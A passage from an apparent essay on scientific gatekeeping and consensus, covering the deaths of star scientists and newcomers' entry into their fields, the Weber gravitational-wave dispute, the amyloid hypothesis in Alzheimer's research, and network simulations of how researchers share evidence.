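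This is good evidence against blocking through formal positions. It doesn't rule out blocking by referees, because a star can review papers and proposals without holding any office, and the study has no data on who reviewed what.

Azoulay and colleagues think the star's presence was enough to discourage outsiders. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13 percent after the death of a star with an above-median number of citations, but by only 4 percent after the death of a less cited one. The increase was 18 percent for stars with above-median NIH funding and 1 percent for those with below-median funding.

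These differences could also come from ordinary competition. A well-funded laboratory may solve the best problems in its subfield before anyone else can, so an outsider has good reason to work on something else even if she expects a fair hearing. When the head of the laboratory dies, the problems it would have solved next become available to others. This would explain why newcomers stayed away from the most productive stars, even if none of them were afraid to challenge an authority.

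### Collaborators who stayed behind

The star's former co-authors might also keep outsiders away after the star dies. Azoulay and colleagues tested this in the subfields of the more cited stars, where most of the growth had occurred. They measured how many co-authors had sat on NIH panels, how many editorials the co-authors had written (a rough sign of who edited journals), and what share of the subfield's NIH funding the co-authors held.

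| Co-authors' influence | Rise in non-collaborators' papers, less influence | Rise in non-collaborators' papers, more influence |
|---|---|---|
| Editorials written | 16% | 9% |
| Seats on NIH panels | 14% | −7% |
| Share of the subfield's NIH funding | 19% | 9% |

All three differences point in the same direction, but the estimates are imprecise. The −7 percent estimate comes from a small group of subfields, with a 95 percent interval of about −23 to 11 percent. *The Social Abduction of Science* (2021) concludes that outsiders did not come in when the star's collaborators kept editorial influence or control of funding. This claim is too strong for editorial influence, where the estimate is still a 9 percent increase.

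The pattern also doesn't hold for the less cited stars. In their subfields, outsiders published about 16 percent more when the star's co-authors had sat on NIH panels, and no more when the co-authors hadn't. Azoulay and colleagues warn that all these comparisons are correlational, because subfields with powerful co-authors may differ in other ways.

### Subfields that agree with themselves

Even without powerful gatekeepers, a subfield may look hard to enter if its members agree on which questions and methods are worthwhile. Azoulay and colleagues measured this agreement by how similar the subfield's papers were and how often they cited other papers from the same subfield. They measured social closeness by how often two coauthors of the same person had also written with each other.

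In the subfields of the more cited stars, non-collaborators' papers rose by 22 percent where papers were less alike and by 7 percent where they were more alike. The rise was 18 percent in subfields with fewer internal citations and 10 percent in those with more. It was 14 percent where co-author networks were looser and 7 percent where they were tighter. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the article treats them as tentative.

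A tight network of co-authors is close to what Price and Crane meant by an invisible college. If these estimates are right, such a group can discourage newcomers without anyone in it deciding to keep them out. Members may see an outsider's work as irrelevant because of assumptions they share, or the outsider may expect them to.

### Deterrence and exclusion

Suppose moving into a new field takes an outsider 3 units of effort and success there is worth 10. She should move if she thinks her chance of success is above 30 percent. If the real chance is 40 percent but the star's reputation leads her to put it at 20 percent, she stays away, although the field would probably have been worth entering. She never submits anything, so she never finds out that her estimate was too low.

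If the real chance is 20 percent because the star's allies reject outsiders, and she knows this, she stays away too, so there is again no rejection to record. A few harsh rejections that people still talk about years later could have the same effect as a policy of blocking everyone. Deterrence and exclusion are therefore less distinct than they seem, and the absence of recent rejections doesn't show that a field is open.

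Azoulay favours the more innocent explanation. In the American Economic Association's *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019), he and his co-authors suggest that researchers with different ideas stay away without necessarily being told to, because the field seems to have settled on its questions and methods. Fairer refereeing would help people whom referees now reject, but those who don't submit would first need a reason to believe that refereeing had become fairer.

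Exclusion is easier to study when it takes the form of a rule. arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, requires new authors to get an endorsement, and it tightened the requirement in January 2026. *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science* (2026), a preprint, estimates that the number of newcomers then fell by 49 percent in both quantitative biology and economics and by 21 percent in computer science. In physics and mathematics it fell by about 6 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

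The preprint links the large drops to sparse co-authorship, since newcomers in such fields may know nobody who can endorse them. But by its own measure, co-authorship is even sparser in mathematics than in economics. Some of the missing newcomers may also have given up without asking anyone for an endorsement, so even a formal rule can keep people out partly by discouraging them from trying.

### Whether the stars stayed too long

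In their working paper, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". They dropped this verdict from the abstract of the published article and wrote in the article that the implications for social welfare are ambiguous.

The evidence that some leaders had stayed too long is mixed. In subfields that had been slowing down before the star's death, newcomers' papers rose by 14 percent, compared with 7 percent in more active ones, which fits the idea. But the rise was also larger where the star had been working with newer ideas than the rest of the subfield, and it was 11 percent after the deaths of stars aged 60 or younger, compared with 1 percent for older stars.

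That is hard to reconcile with the idea that older scientists hold back younger ones. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) interprets the research on star scientists' deaths as evidence about incumbents' position and influence, not just their age. Outsiders may also expect a 70-year-old leader to retire soon, so her death would change their plans less than the death of a 50-year-old leader.

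Scientists who move into one subfield do less work in another, so the newcomers' successes also involve a loss that is hard to measure. Azoulay and colleagues found no increase in the total output of non-collaborators who worked on related topics, and concluded that the new papers replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. But this test included only people who had already published in one of the star's subfields before the death, so it leaves out most of the newcomers and doesn't show whether their total output rose.

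Citations don't settle whether the change was an improvement either. A paper that brings ideas from one field into another can attract readers in both, so it may be cited more than an equally good paper within one field. The study also can't show what the star would have discovered if she had lived longer, or how much the subfield owed to her earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues add that gatekeeping may help a field early on, when shared assumptions and methods let people build on one another's results, and that the prospect of leading a field may encourage scientists to take risks.

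Later researchers have reused the data for other purposes. For example, *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) adjusts for stars' deaths when it analyses how attention to subfields changes, but it is not an independent replication. A replication outside the life sciences would be especially useful. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to have an advantage in replacing a leader where research depends on scarce, expensive equipment. They expect newcomers to meet less resistance in fields where people mostly work alone or in very small groups.

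## How does a small group of experts settle a scientific dispute?

Researchers who enter a subfield usually find some of its questions already settled, often by a handful of people. The sociologist Harry Collins used the term "core set" for the few scientists who are directly involved in testing a disputed claim and who settle it through their interactions. Everyone else accepts their answer because hardly anyone else has the equipment or skill to check it. Unlike the members of an invisible college, who are in friendly contact, the members of a core set may be rivals who share nothing except the dispute.

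Collins's main case is the claim by Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, to have detected gravitational waves. In *Gravity's Ghost*, Collins (2011) recalls traveling across North America in 1972 to interview scientists about this and three other topics. In 1975 he went back to ask what had changed their minds.

### Weber's aluminium bars

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that violent cosmic events send out ripples in space, called gravitational waves. Weber reasoned that such a wave would make a large aluminium bar ring faintly, and he attached crystals that turned the vibration into an electrical signal. Heat and local disturbances also shake a bar, so he compared two bars far apart and counted the moments when both jumped at once. To estimate how many of these coincidences were accidental, he shifted one record in time against the other and counted again.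 If the unshifted records had more coincidences, he took the excess as evidence of gravitational waves.

In 1969 Weber reported about seven peaks a day. Physicists found this hard to believe, since it was about a thousand times the rate they expected from Einstein's theory. *The Search for Gravitational Waves* explains that even one event a day from the centre of the galaxy would have made the galaxy lose so much mass that its outermost stars should have visibly shifted. But people were impressed that the peaks seemed to follow a 24-hour cycle, as if they came when the bars were turned towards the galactic centre. The cycle later disappeared from Weber's data. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, notes that a real cycle would have lasted 12 hours, because the Earth doesn't block gravitational waves.

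Groups at Bell Labs and in Moscow, Yorktown Heights, Rochester, Munich and Glasgow ran their own experiments and found no gravitational waves. By 1975 almost all physicists had rejected Weber's claim to have detected them, though he defended it until he died in 2000.

### The experimenters' regress

Collins argued that six failures to detect gravitational waves did not by themselves outweigh Weber's one reported success. A good detector finds the waves if they exist, but whether they exist in detectable amounts is what the detector is supposed to show. Someone who believes in the waves can therefore say that the six groups built poor detectors, while a skeptic can say the same of Weber. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. It arises because experiments take skill that nobody can fully write down, so the usual sign that a team has done one properly is that it got the right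 result.

A little probability shows how far the regress reaches. Suppose each detector has a chance *g* of finding the waves if they are real, and there is also a chance *c* that all the detectors share a flaw that hides them. If the waves are real, the chance that *n* detectors all find nothing is

*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *g*)ⁿ.

With six detectors, *g* = 1/2 and *c* = 1/5, this comes to about 21 percent. A physicist who began at 50 percent should now put the chance that the waves are real at about 18 percent. One who began 99 percent sure, as Weber may have been, should still be about 95 percent sure. Building more detectors of the same kind would barely change either estimate, because the 20 percent chance of a shared flaw would remain. If someone shows that the chance of a shared flaw is only 2 percent, the first physicist's estimate should drop to about 3 percent and the second's to about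 78 percent.

The argument was therefore mostly about whether the critics' detectors had a flaw in common, and nobody could read that off the six results.

### Reputation and a forceful paper

Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* lists the reasons scientists gave Collins for trusting one experiment over another. These included whether they had worked with the experimenter before, his personality and intelligence, the size and prestige of his university, his nationality, his earlier failures and how he presented his results. One scientist told Collins that all this had very little to do with science, but that he couldn't examine the experiment as carefully as he would have liked.

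Collins inferred that no set of scientific criteria could have settled the dispute. Feiten objects that people may use gossip and reputation even when better criteria exist. This objection seems right, particularly for physicists outside the core set, who had to decide whom to believe without spending months on someone else's data. The interviews are good evidence that reputation influenced individual judgements, but weaker evidence about what would have happened without it.

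*Son of Seven Sexes* (Collins, 1981) examines how the dispute ended. It describes the early negative results as ambivalent, since each group could have missed the waves through lack of skill. The physicist Richard Garwin, disguised as "Q" in Collins's later book, then published the first flat statement that Weber was wrong, and others began to write in the same way. A member of Garwin's group told Collins that an ordinary paper saying they had looked and found nothing "would have just sunk without trace". He said that by then the group was no longer really doing physics, and wanted a result firm enough for a reputable journal, to end the affair.

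### Franklin's reply and Collins's answer

Allan Franklin, a physicist who turned to the philosophy of experiment, thinks that ordinary evidence decided the case. *Experiment in Physics* (1998), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he co-wrote, reports that the critics exchanged data and computer programs and confirmed one another's results. They put pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them, while Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses. Weber answered that real gravitational waves must last longer than these pulses, and that his method was better at finding long ones. The critics then used his method to search their own data for long pulses and still found nothing.

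Weber's work had serious faults too. He admitted to a programming error that had produced false coincidences. He once reported coincidences between two detectors whose data turned out to have been recorded four hours apart. His critics suspected him of adjusting the signal threshold until he got the best result, and Garwin and his colleague James Levine showed by computer simulation that this could create a signal out of noise.

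In terms of the formula, calibration raised *g*, and borrowing Weber's method lowered *c*. Collins replied that calibration also needs an assumption. An electrical pulse enters at one end of the bar, whereas a gravitational wave acts on all of it, so a detector that responds to the pulse might miss the wave. One researcher took this seriously enough to build a small rotating bar whose gravity would disturb his detector. In *Changing Order*, Collins (1985) argues that Weber could have held out longer if he had refused to accept calibration by electrical pulses. In a note on the dispute, Collins adds that he claims neither that the critics were irrational nor that replication is impossible, though Franklin seems to read him that way.

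Franklin and Collins are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Franklin agrees that the physicists applied no formal rule, and calls their decision a reasoned judgement. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he calls the gravitational-wave case atypical, because the test signal in most experiments is plainly a fair substitute for the real one, but he accepts that Collins's questions about calibration need answers. Collins accepts that people can make such decisions sensibly. They still disagree about what settled the dispute. Franklin thinks the checks were good enough to persuade a reasonable person, while Collins thinks somebody had to persuade the community to treat them as good enough.

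Franklin makes the stronger case on whether the decision was reasonable. The critics had looked for the shared flaws that Weber proposed, and an untested difference between two kinds of pulse is a weak reason to believe in a signal a thousand times too frequent. Collins is more convincing on why the argument stopped when it did. The Munich researchers Kafka and Schnupp, who had copied Weber's equipment more closely than anyone else, didn't publish their final result until 1978. They wrote that it had become obvious long before then that his pulses didn't exist.

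Reputation mattered most after 1975. In 1976 Weber and his collaborators answered the charge about thresholds with data in which the signal still appeared at several settings. Franklin found 14 citations of this reply, three of them by its own authors, compared with 149 for one of Weber's 1970 papers. Nobody tried to refute it. Weber may have deserved to be ignored, but other physicists would probably have ignored a correct reply from him too.

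### When a test has no agreed result

The regress doesn't affect every experiment. Collins also studied a type of laser that was very hard to build, but everyone agreed on how to test it, because a working one could vaporise concrete. A builder whose laser couldn't do this knew he had made a mistake. A field is exposed to the regress when it has no such agreed test.

Such a field can still lower the chance of a shared flaw. It can ask the losing side which flaw it suspects and then look for it. It can also test its own ability to notice an effect. The teams that ran later gravitational-wave detectors had a few insiders secretly add fake signals to the data to see how everyone else would interpret them. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, points out that the teams still had to agree on what these data meant. But a group that finds a hidden fake has at least shown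 that it doesn't dismiss every signal.

When a detector recorded a gravitational wave in September 2015, Collins himself concluded within days that it was "the real thing". The detection doesn't vindicate Weber, because far more sensitive instruments than his have found nothing like the several strong pulses a day he reported.

### The amyloid hypothesis

Weber's critics worked in several countries and didn't need his approval for their grants. Alzheimer's researchers have often depended much more on one another. Most of them have believed that the disease begins when a protein fragment, beta-amyloid, builds up in the brain and forms plaques. Researchers who doubted this theory had to apply for money from panels that included its supporters.

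The funder also had a stake in the dispute. APM Reports (2019) traces the field's narrowness to the 1970s, when a few neurologists and leaders of the new National Institute on Aging argued that mental decline in old age was the same illness as Alzheimer's disease, then the name for a rare dementia of middle age. They told Congress that enough money would soon bring a cure. The neurobiologist Karl Herrup gave a similar account in a 2021 interview with the podcaster Chris O'Leary, saying that ageing was too vague a target to raise funds against and that a disease was a better one.

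Scientists had good reasons to suspect amyloid. From the late 1980s, geneticists found several mutations that raise amyloid levels and cause Alzheimer's before age 65. Mice with such a mutation developed plaques and memory loss, and improved when researchers removed the amyloid. But inherited early cases make up only about 5 percent of all Alzheimer's cases, and pathologists kept finding plaques in old people who had died with their minds intact. Herrup estimates that almost 30 percent of such people have plaques.

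Many researchers concluded that these people had "preclinical" Alzheimer's and had died before the symptoms began. Herrup calls this nonsense as a basis for research. The reasoning resembles the experimenters' regress, because if plaques define the disease, a healthy person with plaques can't count against the idea that plaques cause it. Researchers can still test the redefinition, because it predicts that healthy people with plaques will become demented sooner than those without them.

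### What the dissenters reported

In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley published an article in the health news outlet STAT based on more than two dozen interviews with scientists who had worked outside the amyloid hypothesis. They said they had run into trouble with gatekeepers at every stage.

Ruth Itzhaki of the University of Manchester found herpes virus in the brains of Alzheimer's patients in 1991. Nearly half a dozen journals rejected the paper before a less prominent one accepted it. In 2004 she applied to the Alzheimer's Association, an American charity, for a fellowship meant for work that challenges orthodoxy. One of the four reviewers gave her top marks, but another called her topic "fringe", a third was also dismissive, and she didn't get the fellowship. In 2010 a reviewer of another of her proposals criticized her for having few papers in the most highly regarded journals. Through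 the Matthew effect, her earlier rejections had become a reason to reject her again.

Rachael Neve, who helped discover one of the amyloid mutations, said that an official at another federal institute advised her to collaborate with "the amyloid people" if she wanted further grants. George Perry of the University of Texas at San Antonio said a friend on a review panel told him that his application had failed because of his views on amyloid. According to Zaven Khachaturian, who oversaw early federal funding for Alzheimer's research, supporters of the amyloid hypothesis came to fill the drug companies, the journals and the review panels.

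Herrup's book *How Not to Study a Disease* makes the same complaint. A review quotes what someone told him early in his career: "if you’re not studying amyloid, you’re not studying Alzheimer’s". The reviewer agrees with Herrup about the field but finds his history selective, and says his proposal to steer money to researchers outside the amyloid camp may be "a tad self-serving".

The defenders answered that money was short. Paul Aisen of the University of Southern California told Begley that panels had a duty to choose the most promising studies and had done so. He rejected the idea that more openness would have brought faster progress. Dennis Selkoe of Harvard, another leading supporter of the hypothesis, denied that anyone had deliberately tried to block rivals, but he had "no doubt" that broader research would have taken the field further.

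Most of the dissenters' stories are one-sided, and Begley had looked for people with such stories. Most grant applicants are turned down, whatever they believe, as more than three quarters were in the Australian competition that Graves and colleagues analysed. To show that panels treated dissenters worse, someone would have to compare the success rates of amyloid and other proposals of similar quality, and the interviews don't allow that comparison. There are also counterexamples, such as Nikolaos Robakis of Mount Sinai, who had federal funding throughout even though he felt that the amyloid camp saw him as a traitor.

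Still, several of the stories rest on more than the complaints of researchers whose ideas were rejected. Begley saw documents from Itzhaki's applications, and Khachaturian and Selkoe had no rejected theory of their own to defend. The dissenters' account could also be true without a conspiracy. Herrup told O'Leary that he saw no evil intent, although he uses the word "cabal" himself. Reviewers who sincerely thought the rival ideas were wrong would have produced much the same result through cognitive particularism, the preference for one's own school of thought.

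### The retracted paper

In 2006 a team at the University of Minnesota reported in *Nature* that one form of beta-amyloid, a small cluster of molecules, impaired memory in rats. Other researchers cited the paper more than two thousand times. The journalist Charles Piller recalls in *How Decades Of Research Misconduct Stalled An Alzheimer's Cure* that a whistleblower brought him evidence of apparent misconduct in dementia research in December 2021. His reporting in *Science* in 2022 raised doubts about the paper's images, and *Nature* published the paper's retraction in 2024 because some of them showed signs of manipulation.

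The headline over Piller's excerpt blames misconduct for stalling a cure, which is more than this one paper can support. The genetic evidence was fifteen years older than the paper and didn't depend on it, and most of the antibodies that companies tested targeted other forms of amyloid. The paper is better evidence of how the field checked itself, since a famous result that fitted the prevailing view went sixteen years before its images drew wide attention.

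### What the antibody trials found

For about twenty years, drugs that attacked amyloid failed to help patients. Scientific American's *A Harder Look at Alzheimer’s Causes and Treatments* describes how Biogen stopped two large trials of its antibody aducanumab in March 2019, then announced months later that patients on the highest doses in one of them had benefited. The American regulator, the FDA, approved the drug in June 2021 because it removed amyloid plaques. In Being Patient's *Where’s Our Alzheimer’s Cure*, Herrup called this "a horrible decision" but also said that the role of amyloid was "not a settled discussion". Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

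Two later antibodies did better. Their trials used an 18-point scale of memory, judgement and daily living, on which higher scores are worse.

| Antibody | Patients | Length | Decline on drug | Decline on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab | 1,795 | 18 months | 1.21 | 1.66 | 0.45 |
| Donanemab | 1,736 | 18 months | 1.72 | 2.42 | 0.70 |

Both differences were far too large to be due to chance, and decline was 27 to 29 percent slower. But both were smaller than the change of about one to two points that researchers often suggest a patient or a doctor would notice. Scans showed brain swelling in about 13 percent of patients on lecanemab and 24 percent on donanemab, compared with about 2 percent on placebo. A third antibody, gantenerumab, removed less amyloid than its makers had hoped and failed in two large trials.

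Treatment may work better if it starts before symptoms. In a 2025 study of people with inherited mutations who had taken gantenerumab for years, the 22 who had taken it longest had an estimated risk of developing symptoms that was about half the usual risk. But these patients had no placebo group for most of that time, and the margin of error included no benefit.

### Suppressed, wrong, or both

Some dissenters held that plaques were only a by-product of neurons dying from some other cause. The trials count against this, because removing a by-product shouldn't slow the disease. Others held that amyloid was one cause among several and that the field had concentrated too heavily on it. They look largely right, since patients who took the better antibodies still declined at more than 70 percent of the usual rate. The New York Review of Books likewise describes the simplest form of the hypothesis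 as incomplete, with the brain's immune system, blood vessels and fats also involved.

The dissenters' treatments have fared badly so far. Begley's article mentioned three that were already in trials. Bryostatin, a drug meant to restore connections between neurons, missed its main goal in a larger trial later in 2019. An anti-inflammatory drug from the company INmune Bio missed its main goal in a trial of about 200 patients in 2025. The same year, researchers at Columbia University reported that an antiviral had brought no benefit in a trial of 120 patients, and that patients on placebo had done somewhat better on the main test of thinking.

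These results make it less likely that the amyloid camp held back a cure. They don't show that the rival ideas are false, because an antiviral given after symptoms appear may come too late. Supporters of amyloid said the same for years about their own failed drugs. Researchers pursued the amyloid hypothesis through about two decades of failed trials before its first clear success. Rejecting the viral hypothesis after one trial of 120 people would hold it to a much harsher standard.

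Most likely, the dissenters were partly right about amyloid, had alternatives that were mostly unproven, and were at a real disadvantage in testing their ideas. It is impossible to say how much time the field lost.

### Telling reasonable closure from premature closure

Both disputes suggest a test: if the losing side were right, how likely is it that the evidence would have come out by now?

Suppose a rival theory starts with a 20 percent chance of being true, and a proper study would confirm a true theory 80 percent of the time. If someone has done the study and found nothing, the chance falls to about 5 percent, and the field can reasonably move on. But if there was only a one-in-ten chance that anyone would get the money to do the study, the absence of evidence lowers the theory's chance only to about 19 percent, and a field that moves on at that point has closed the question too early.

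Physicists gave Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves a fair test. Six groups that didn't depend on his opponents for money looked for the waves, some using his own method of analysis, and each would have become famous by confirming his result. Physicists rejected only that result and went on building better detectors, which some justified by citing the dispute.

The rivals to amyloid fail the test for most of the period from 1990 to 2015. The founder of INmune Bio told Begley that, by his estimate, 90 percent of spending on Alzheimer's research and drugs in 2015 was based on the assumption that removing amyloid was the way to succeed. He was raising money for a competing approach, so the figure may be too high, but even a much lower one would leave few chances to find evidence for a rival theory that was true. The amyloid theory has been tested, and the results support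 it weakly.

Core-set members are poorly placed to run this test on themselves because they tend to think a good rival idea would have found support. An outsider who can't judge the biology can still check facts such as how many rival proposals a funder received, what share it funded, and how many of the reviewers had built their careers on the theory under challenge.

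## What do models show about contact, funding and consensus?

Philosophers and economists use simulations to study these questions because nobody can rerun the history of, say, Alzheimer's research with a different funder or with scientists who talked to one another less. They give a few dozen imaginary researchers simple rules, change who hears from whom or who gets money, and count how often the group ends up with the right answer. Such models can show that something could happen in a field under certain assumptions, but not how often it actually happens.

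### Researchers as gamblers

Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, adapted the best-known of these models from economics in 2007 and extended it in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009). In the model, each researcher chooses between an old method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be better or worse. Economists call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit" slot machines, because a gambler can learn how well a machine pays only by playing it.

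In each round, researchers use whichever method they think is better. They then update their beliefs from their own results and those of their neighbours in a network, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The simulation ends when everyone is nearly sure that the new method is better or everyone has gone back to the old one. Once everyone has gone back, nobody produces more evidence about the new method, so nobody has a reason to return to it.

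Zollman compared a complete network, in which everyone sees everyone's results, with a cycle, in which each researcher sees only two neighbours' results. He also tried a wheel, a cycle with one more researcher in the middle who is connected to all the others. Groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better method.

### How one bad round can end the research

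Suppose the old method succeeds half the time, and the new one succeeds with a probability of either 0.55 or 0.45. A record of *s* successes in *n* trials has a probability proportional to 0.55ˢ × 0.45ⁿ⁻ˢ if the new method is better, and to 0.45ˢ × 0.55ⁿ⁻ˢ if it is worse. Seeing that record therefore multiplies the odds that the new method is better by

(0.55/0.45)²ˢ⁻ⁿ.

The exponent is the number of successes minus the number of failures. A researcher who puts the chance that the new method is better at 0.60 starts with odds of 1.5. Four successes in ten trials lower her belief to about 0.50, so she is close to giving up the new method. Three successes lower it to about 0.40, and she goes back to the old method. If the new method is better, she has about a 10 percent chance of three successes or fewer.

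Suppose four researchers each start with a belief of 0.60 that the new method is better, and it is. If they never communicate, the chance that all four give up after the first round is about 1 in 9,000. If they share all their results, they all judge by the same 40 trials, and 18 successes would lower everyone's belief to 0.40. There is a 13 percent chance of 18 or fewer successes, in which case all four stop at once and no one is left to test the better method.

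Contact still makes each researcher better informed. Over many rounds, a researcher working alone abandons the better method about 37 percent of the time, compared with about 24 percent for the connected group. But four researchers working alone all abandon it only about 2 percent of the time. A sparse network has some of both advantages, because somebody probably keeps testing the method, and those who gave up can hear about it from a neighbour.

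The group needs what Zollman calls transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for researchers to test rival approaches and then gives way to agreement. He found that either limited contact or extreme starting beliefs could produce it, but when he combined the two, the disagreement never ended.

### The stomach ulcer case

Zollman's historical example is the long neglect of bacteria as a cause of stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, but his staining method was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered that a spiral bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, is the main cause of ulcers. Zollman argued that Palmer's study had been too influential, and that the bacterial theory might have been accepted sooner if fewer people had read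 or believed the study.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether there was much bacterial research for Palmer to stop. They searched 162 English-language articles on the causes of ulcers from the decade before his study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed the idea in any detail, while 145 contained words such as "acid". In a wider search of the same database, they found very few articles from before 1954 that mentioned both ulcers and bacteria, and slightly more from the eleven years starting in 1954.

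The bacterial theory of ulcers had lost support for other reasons. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others couldn't reproduce their results. Surgeons were successfully treating ulcers by cutting a nerve that controls acid secretion, and many doctors blamed stress. Researchers often thought that several causes worked together, so their situation also differed from the model's choice between two slot machines.

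The search covered one database and one language, and software had tagged many of the articles, so it may have missed some. The search also can't show how the bacterial theory lost its following before 1943. But it is strong evidence that Palmer's study didn't cause the neglect. Radomski and colleagues doubt that philosophers will easily find a better example. Scientists were also slow to accept Mendel's genetics and continental drift, but a misleading result that everyone had read doesn't seem to have been the reason.

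Radomski and colleagues add that a study that everyone reads also reaches more people who might spot its mistakes. Two researchers had already warned about the staining method, and Palmer cited them. His mistake also differed from those in Zollman's model, where researchers go wrong through bad luck and more trials would correct their errors. More examinations with the same stain would have given Palmer the same wrong answer, just as more gravitational-wave detectors would not have helped if they all had the same flaw.

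### When less contact helps

The researchers in Zollman's model faced a very hard problem, because the new method succeeded with probability 0.501 and the old one with probability 0.5. A researcher who tries the new method 1,000 times should expect 501 successes if it is better and 499 if it is worse, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 16.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) reran the simulations with different parameter values. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network fell below 2 percent when the better method's success rate was 0.51, and disappeared at 0.525 and above. The advantage also shrank when there were more researchers or when they collected more data between updates.

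In a community of 100 working on Zollman's original problem, the complete network found the better method in 99.12 percent of the simulations, and the cycle found it in all of them. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle took 1,977. A field would have to value the extra 0.88 percentage points of reliability very highly to accept that delay.

Less contact therefore helps only when a community is small, has little data and is choosing between options that are nearly equally good. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that advice to reduce contact would be odd in practice, since researchers would have to ignore one another's data when they have the least of it. They also doubt that anyone knows which real fields resemble the model closely enough for the advice to apply.

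The advantage of less-connected networks can reverse in related models. In one, eight researchers sometimes test the method that looks worse. The cycle does better than the complete network when they do this 5 percent of the time, but worse when they do it 35 percent of the time. At the higher rate, the researchers produce enough diversity by themselves, and contact spreads what they learn. Well-connected communities also do better when some members push a fixed view regardless of the evidence, presumably because the others need plenty of honest data to outweigh that influence.

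### Hearing verdicts without the data

In Zollman's models, researchers share their full results, but real researchers often learn only what a colleague has concluded. Zollman's 2025 review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, covers models of this second situation, which economists call information cascades. In one example, several people take turns drawing three marbles from a bag. Each announces whether she thinks the bag holds more red or more blue marbles, but doesn't show the others what she drew.

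Suppose the first three people say "red", and the fourth draws two blue marbles and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two red marbles, which cancels out the fourth person's draw, and the second announcement makes red more likely. The fourth person therefore says "red", and those who follow reason in the same way. Many people can then agree on the wrong colour even though their pooled marbles would have given them the right one. Groups in laboratory experiments have largely behaved as these models predict.

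A field with a few central people has a related problem. If everyone repeatedly moves towards the average opinion of their contacts, the people with the most contacts get the most weight, because others count their opinions again each time they hear them repeated. In two experiments, group estimates did drift towards the first guesses of the best-connected participants. This is harmful if everyone is equally reliable, but it can help if the best-connected people know the most. So whether a leading researcher's influence is good for a field depends on how she got it, and in the Pólya urn model people can become prominent by luck.

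### Other ways to keep a rival idea alive

A group can avoid dropping a good method too early without restricting contact. In the example with four researchers, one of them only needs to keep using the new method, whatever she believes, while the others keep reading her results. If the method is better, the evidence will eventually persuade them to return to it. If it is worse, she gets one fewer success in every 20 trials than she would with the old method.

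A scientist who works on an unpopular theory takes the risk herself while everyone benefits, so too few people will volunteer. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, therefore give funders the main role. They suggest that funders spend most of their money on the most promising ideas but set some aside for less promising ones. Long grants could protect laboratories that work on an unpopular theory and can't easily switch, and extra rewards could compensate people for the risk. Where experts disagree about what is promising, funders could choose among good proposals by lottery.

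Wu and O'Connor are less enthusiastic about other sources of diversity. In models, mild stubbornness and confirmation bias help a community because people keep testing ideas they would otherwise have dropped. Too much of either splits the community into camps that never agree, and nobody knows how to give scientists the right amount. Ignoring some colleagues has a similar effect. The ignored colleagues may learn faster than the rest because they see everyone's results, so Wu and O'Connor recommend promoting their work instead of preserving the injustice.

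They do see a use for temporary separation. Four teams on the Event Horizon Telescope, which produced the first image of a black hole, each made their own picture without seeing the others', then compared them. Working independently let the teams test whether different methods would give the same result, without permanently losing access to one another's data.

All these measures delay agreement, which can harm patients by keeping them on the worse treatment for longer. Companies can also exploit the disagreement, as the tobacco industry did when it paid for research on asbestos to cast doubt on smoking as the main cause of lung disease. But bandit models may understate how much diversity a field needs. A drug that loses to its rival may still work very well in combination with another treatment, and researchers won't discover this if they have all stopped studying it.

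Relying on funders also assumes that they can recognise a neglected idea and want to support it. Wu and O'Connor note that funders can coordinate research most easily when one or a few of them pay for nearly all of it. But a funder with that much influence can also end research on an idea by losing interest in it.

### How a funder can bias a field without corrupting anyone

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe how a company can influence science by choosing scientists who already say what it wants them to say. People who worry about funders usually imagine them changing what scientists say instead.

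Their example is a class of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Irregular heartbeats precede most heart attacks, so some cardiologists in the 1970s expected that suppressing the irregular beats would save lives. Bernard Lown and his colleagues at Harvard were cautious, treated only high-risk patients and judged drugs by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged the drugs by whether the heartbeat became regular, which they could learn in days or weeks instead of years.

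Drug companies preferred to work with researchers who used the quicker test. The companies organised a conference on how the American regulator should evaluate such drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. When Winkle noticed that the drugs might be deadly and began to test them more strictly, companies cancelled their contracts with him. The quick test became standard even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

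Morganroth had used much the same method before he took industry money, so the money hadn't changed his mind. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection. They turned it into a simulation of 20 researchers by adding four features to Zollman's model:

- Each researcher has a method that makes the drug look better or worse than it is. Some methods are biased one way and some the other.
- A company pays for more trials by researchers whose methods make the drug look good enough. Their colleagues then see more of their results.
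- Researchers occasionally leave, and a newcomer learns her method from someone already in the field. The more trials a researcher runs, the more likely she is to be the teacher.
- Nobody ever changes her method or her beliefs because of money.

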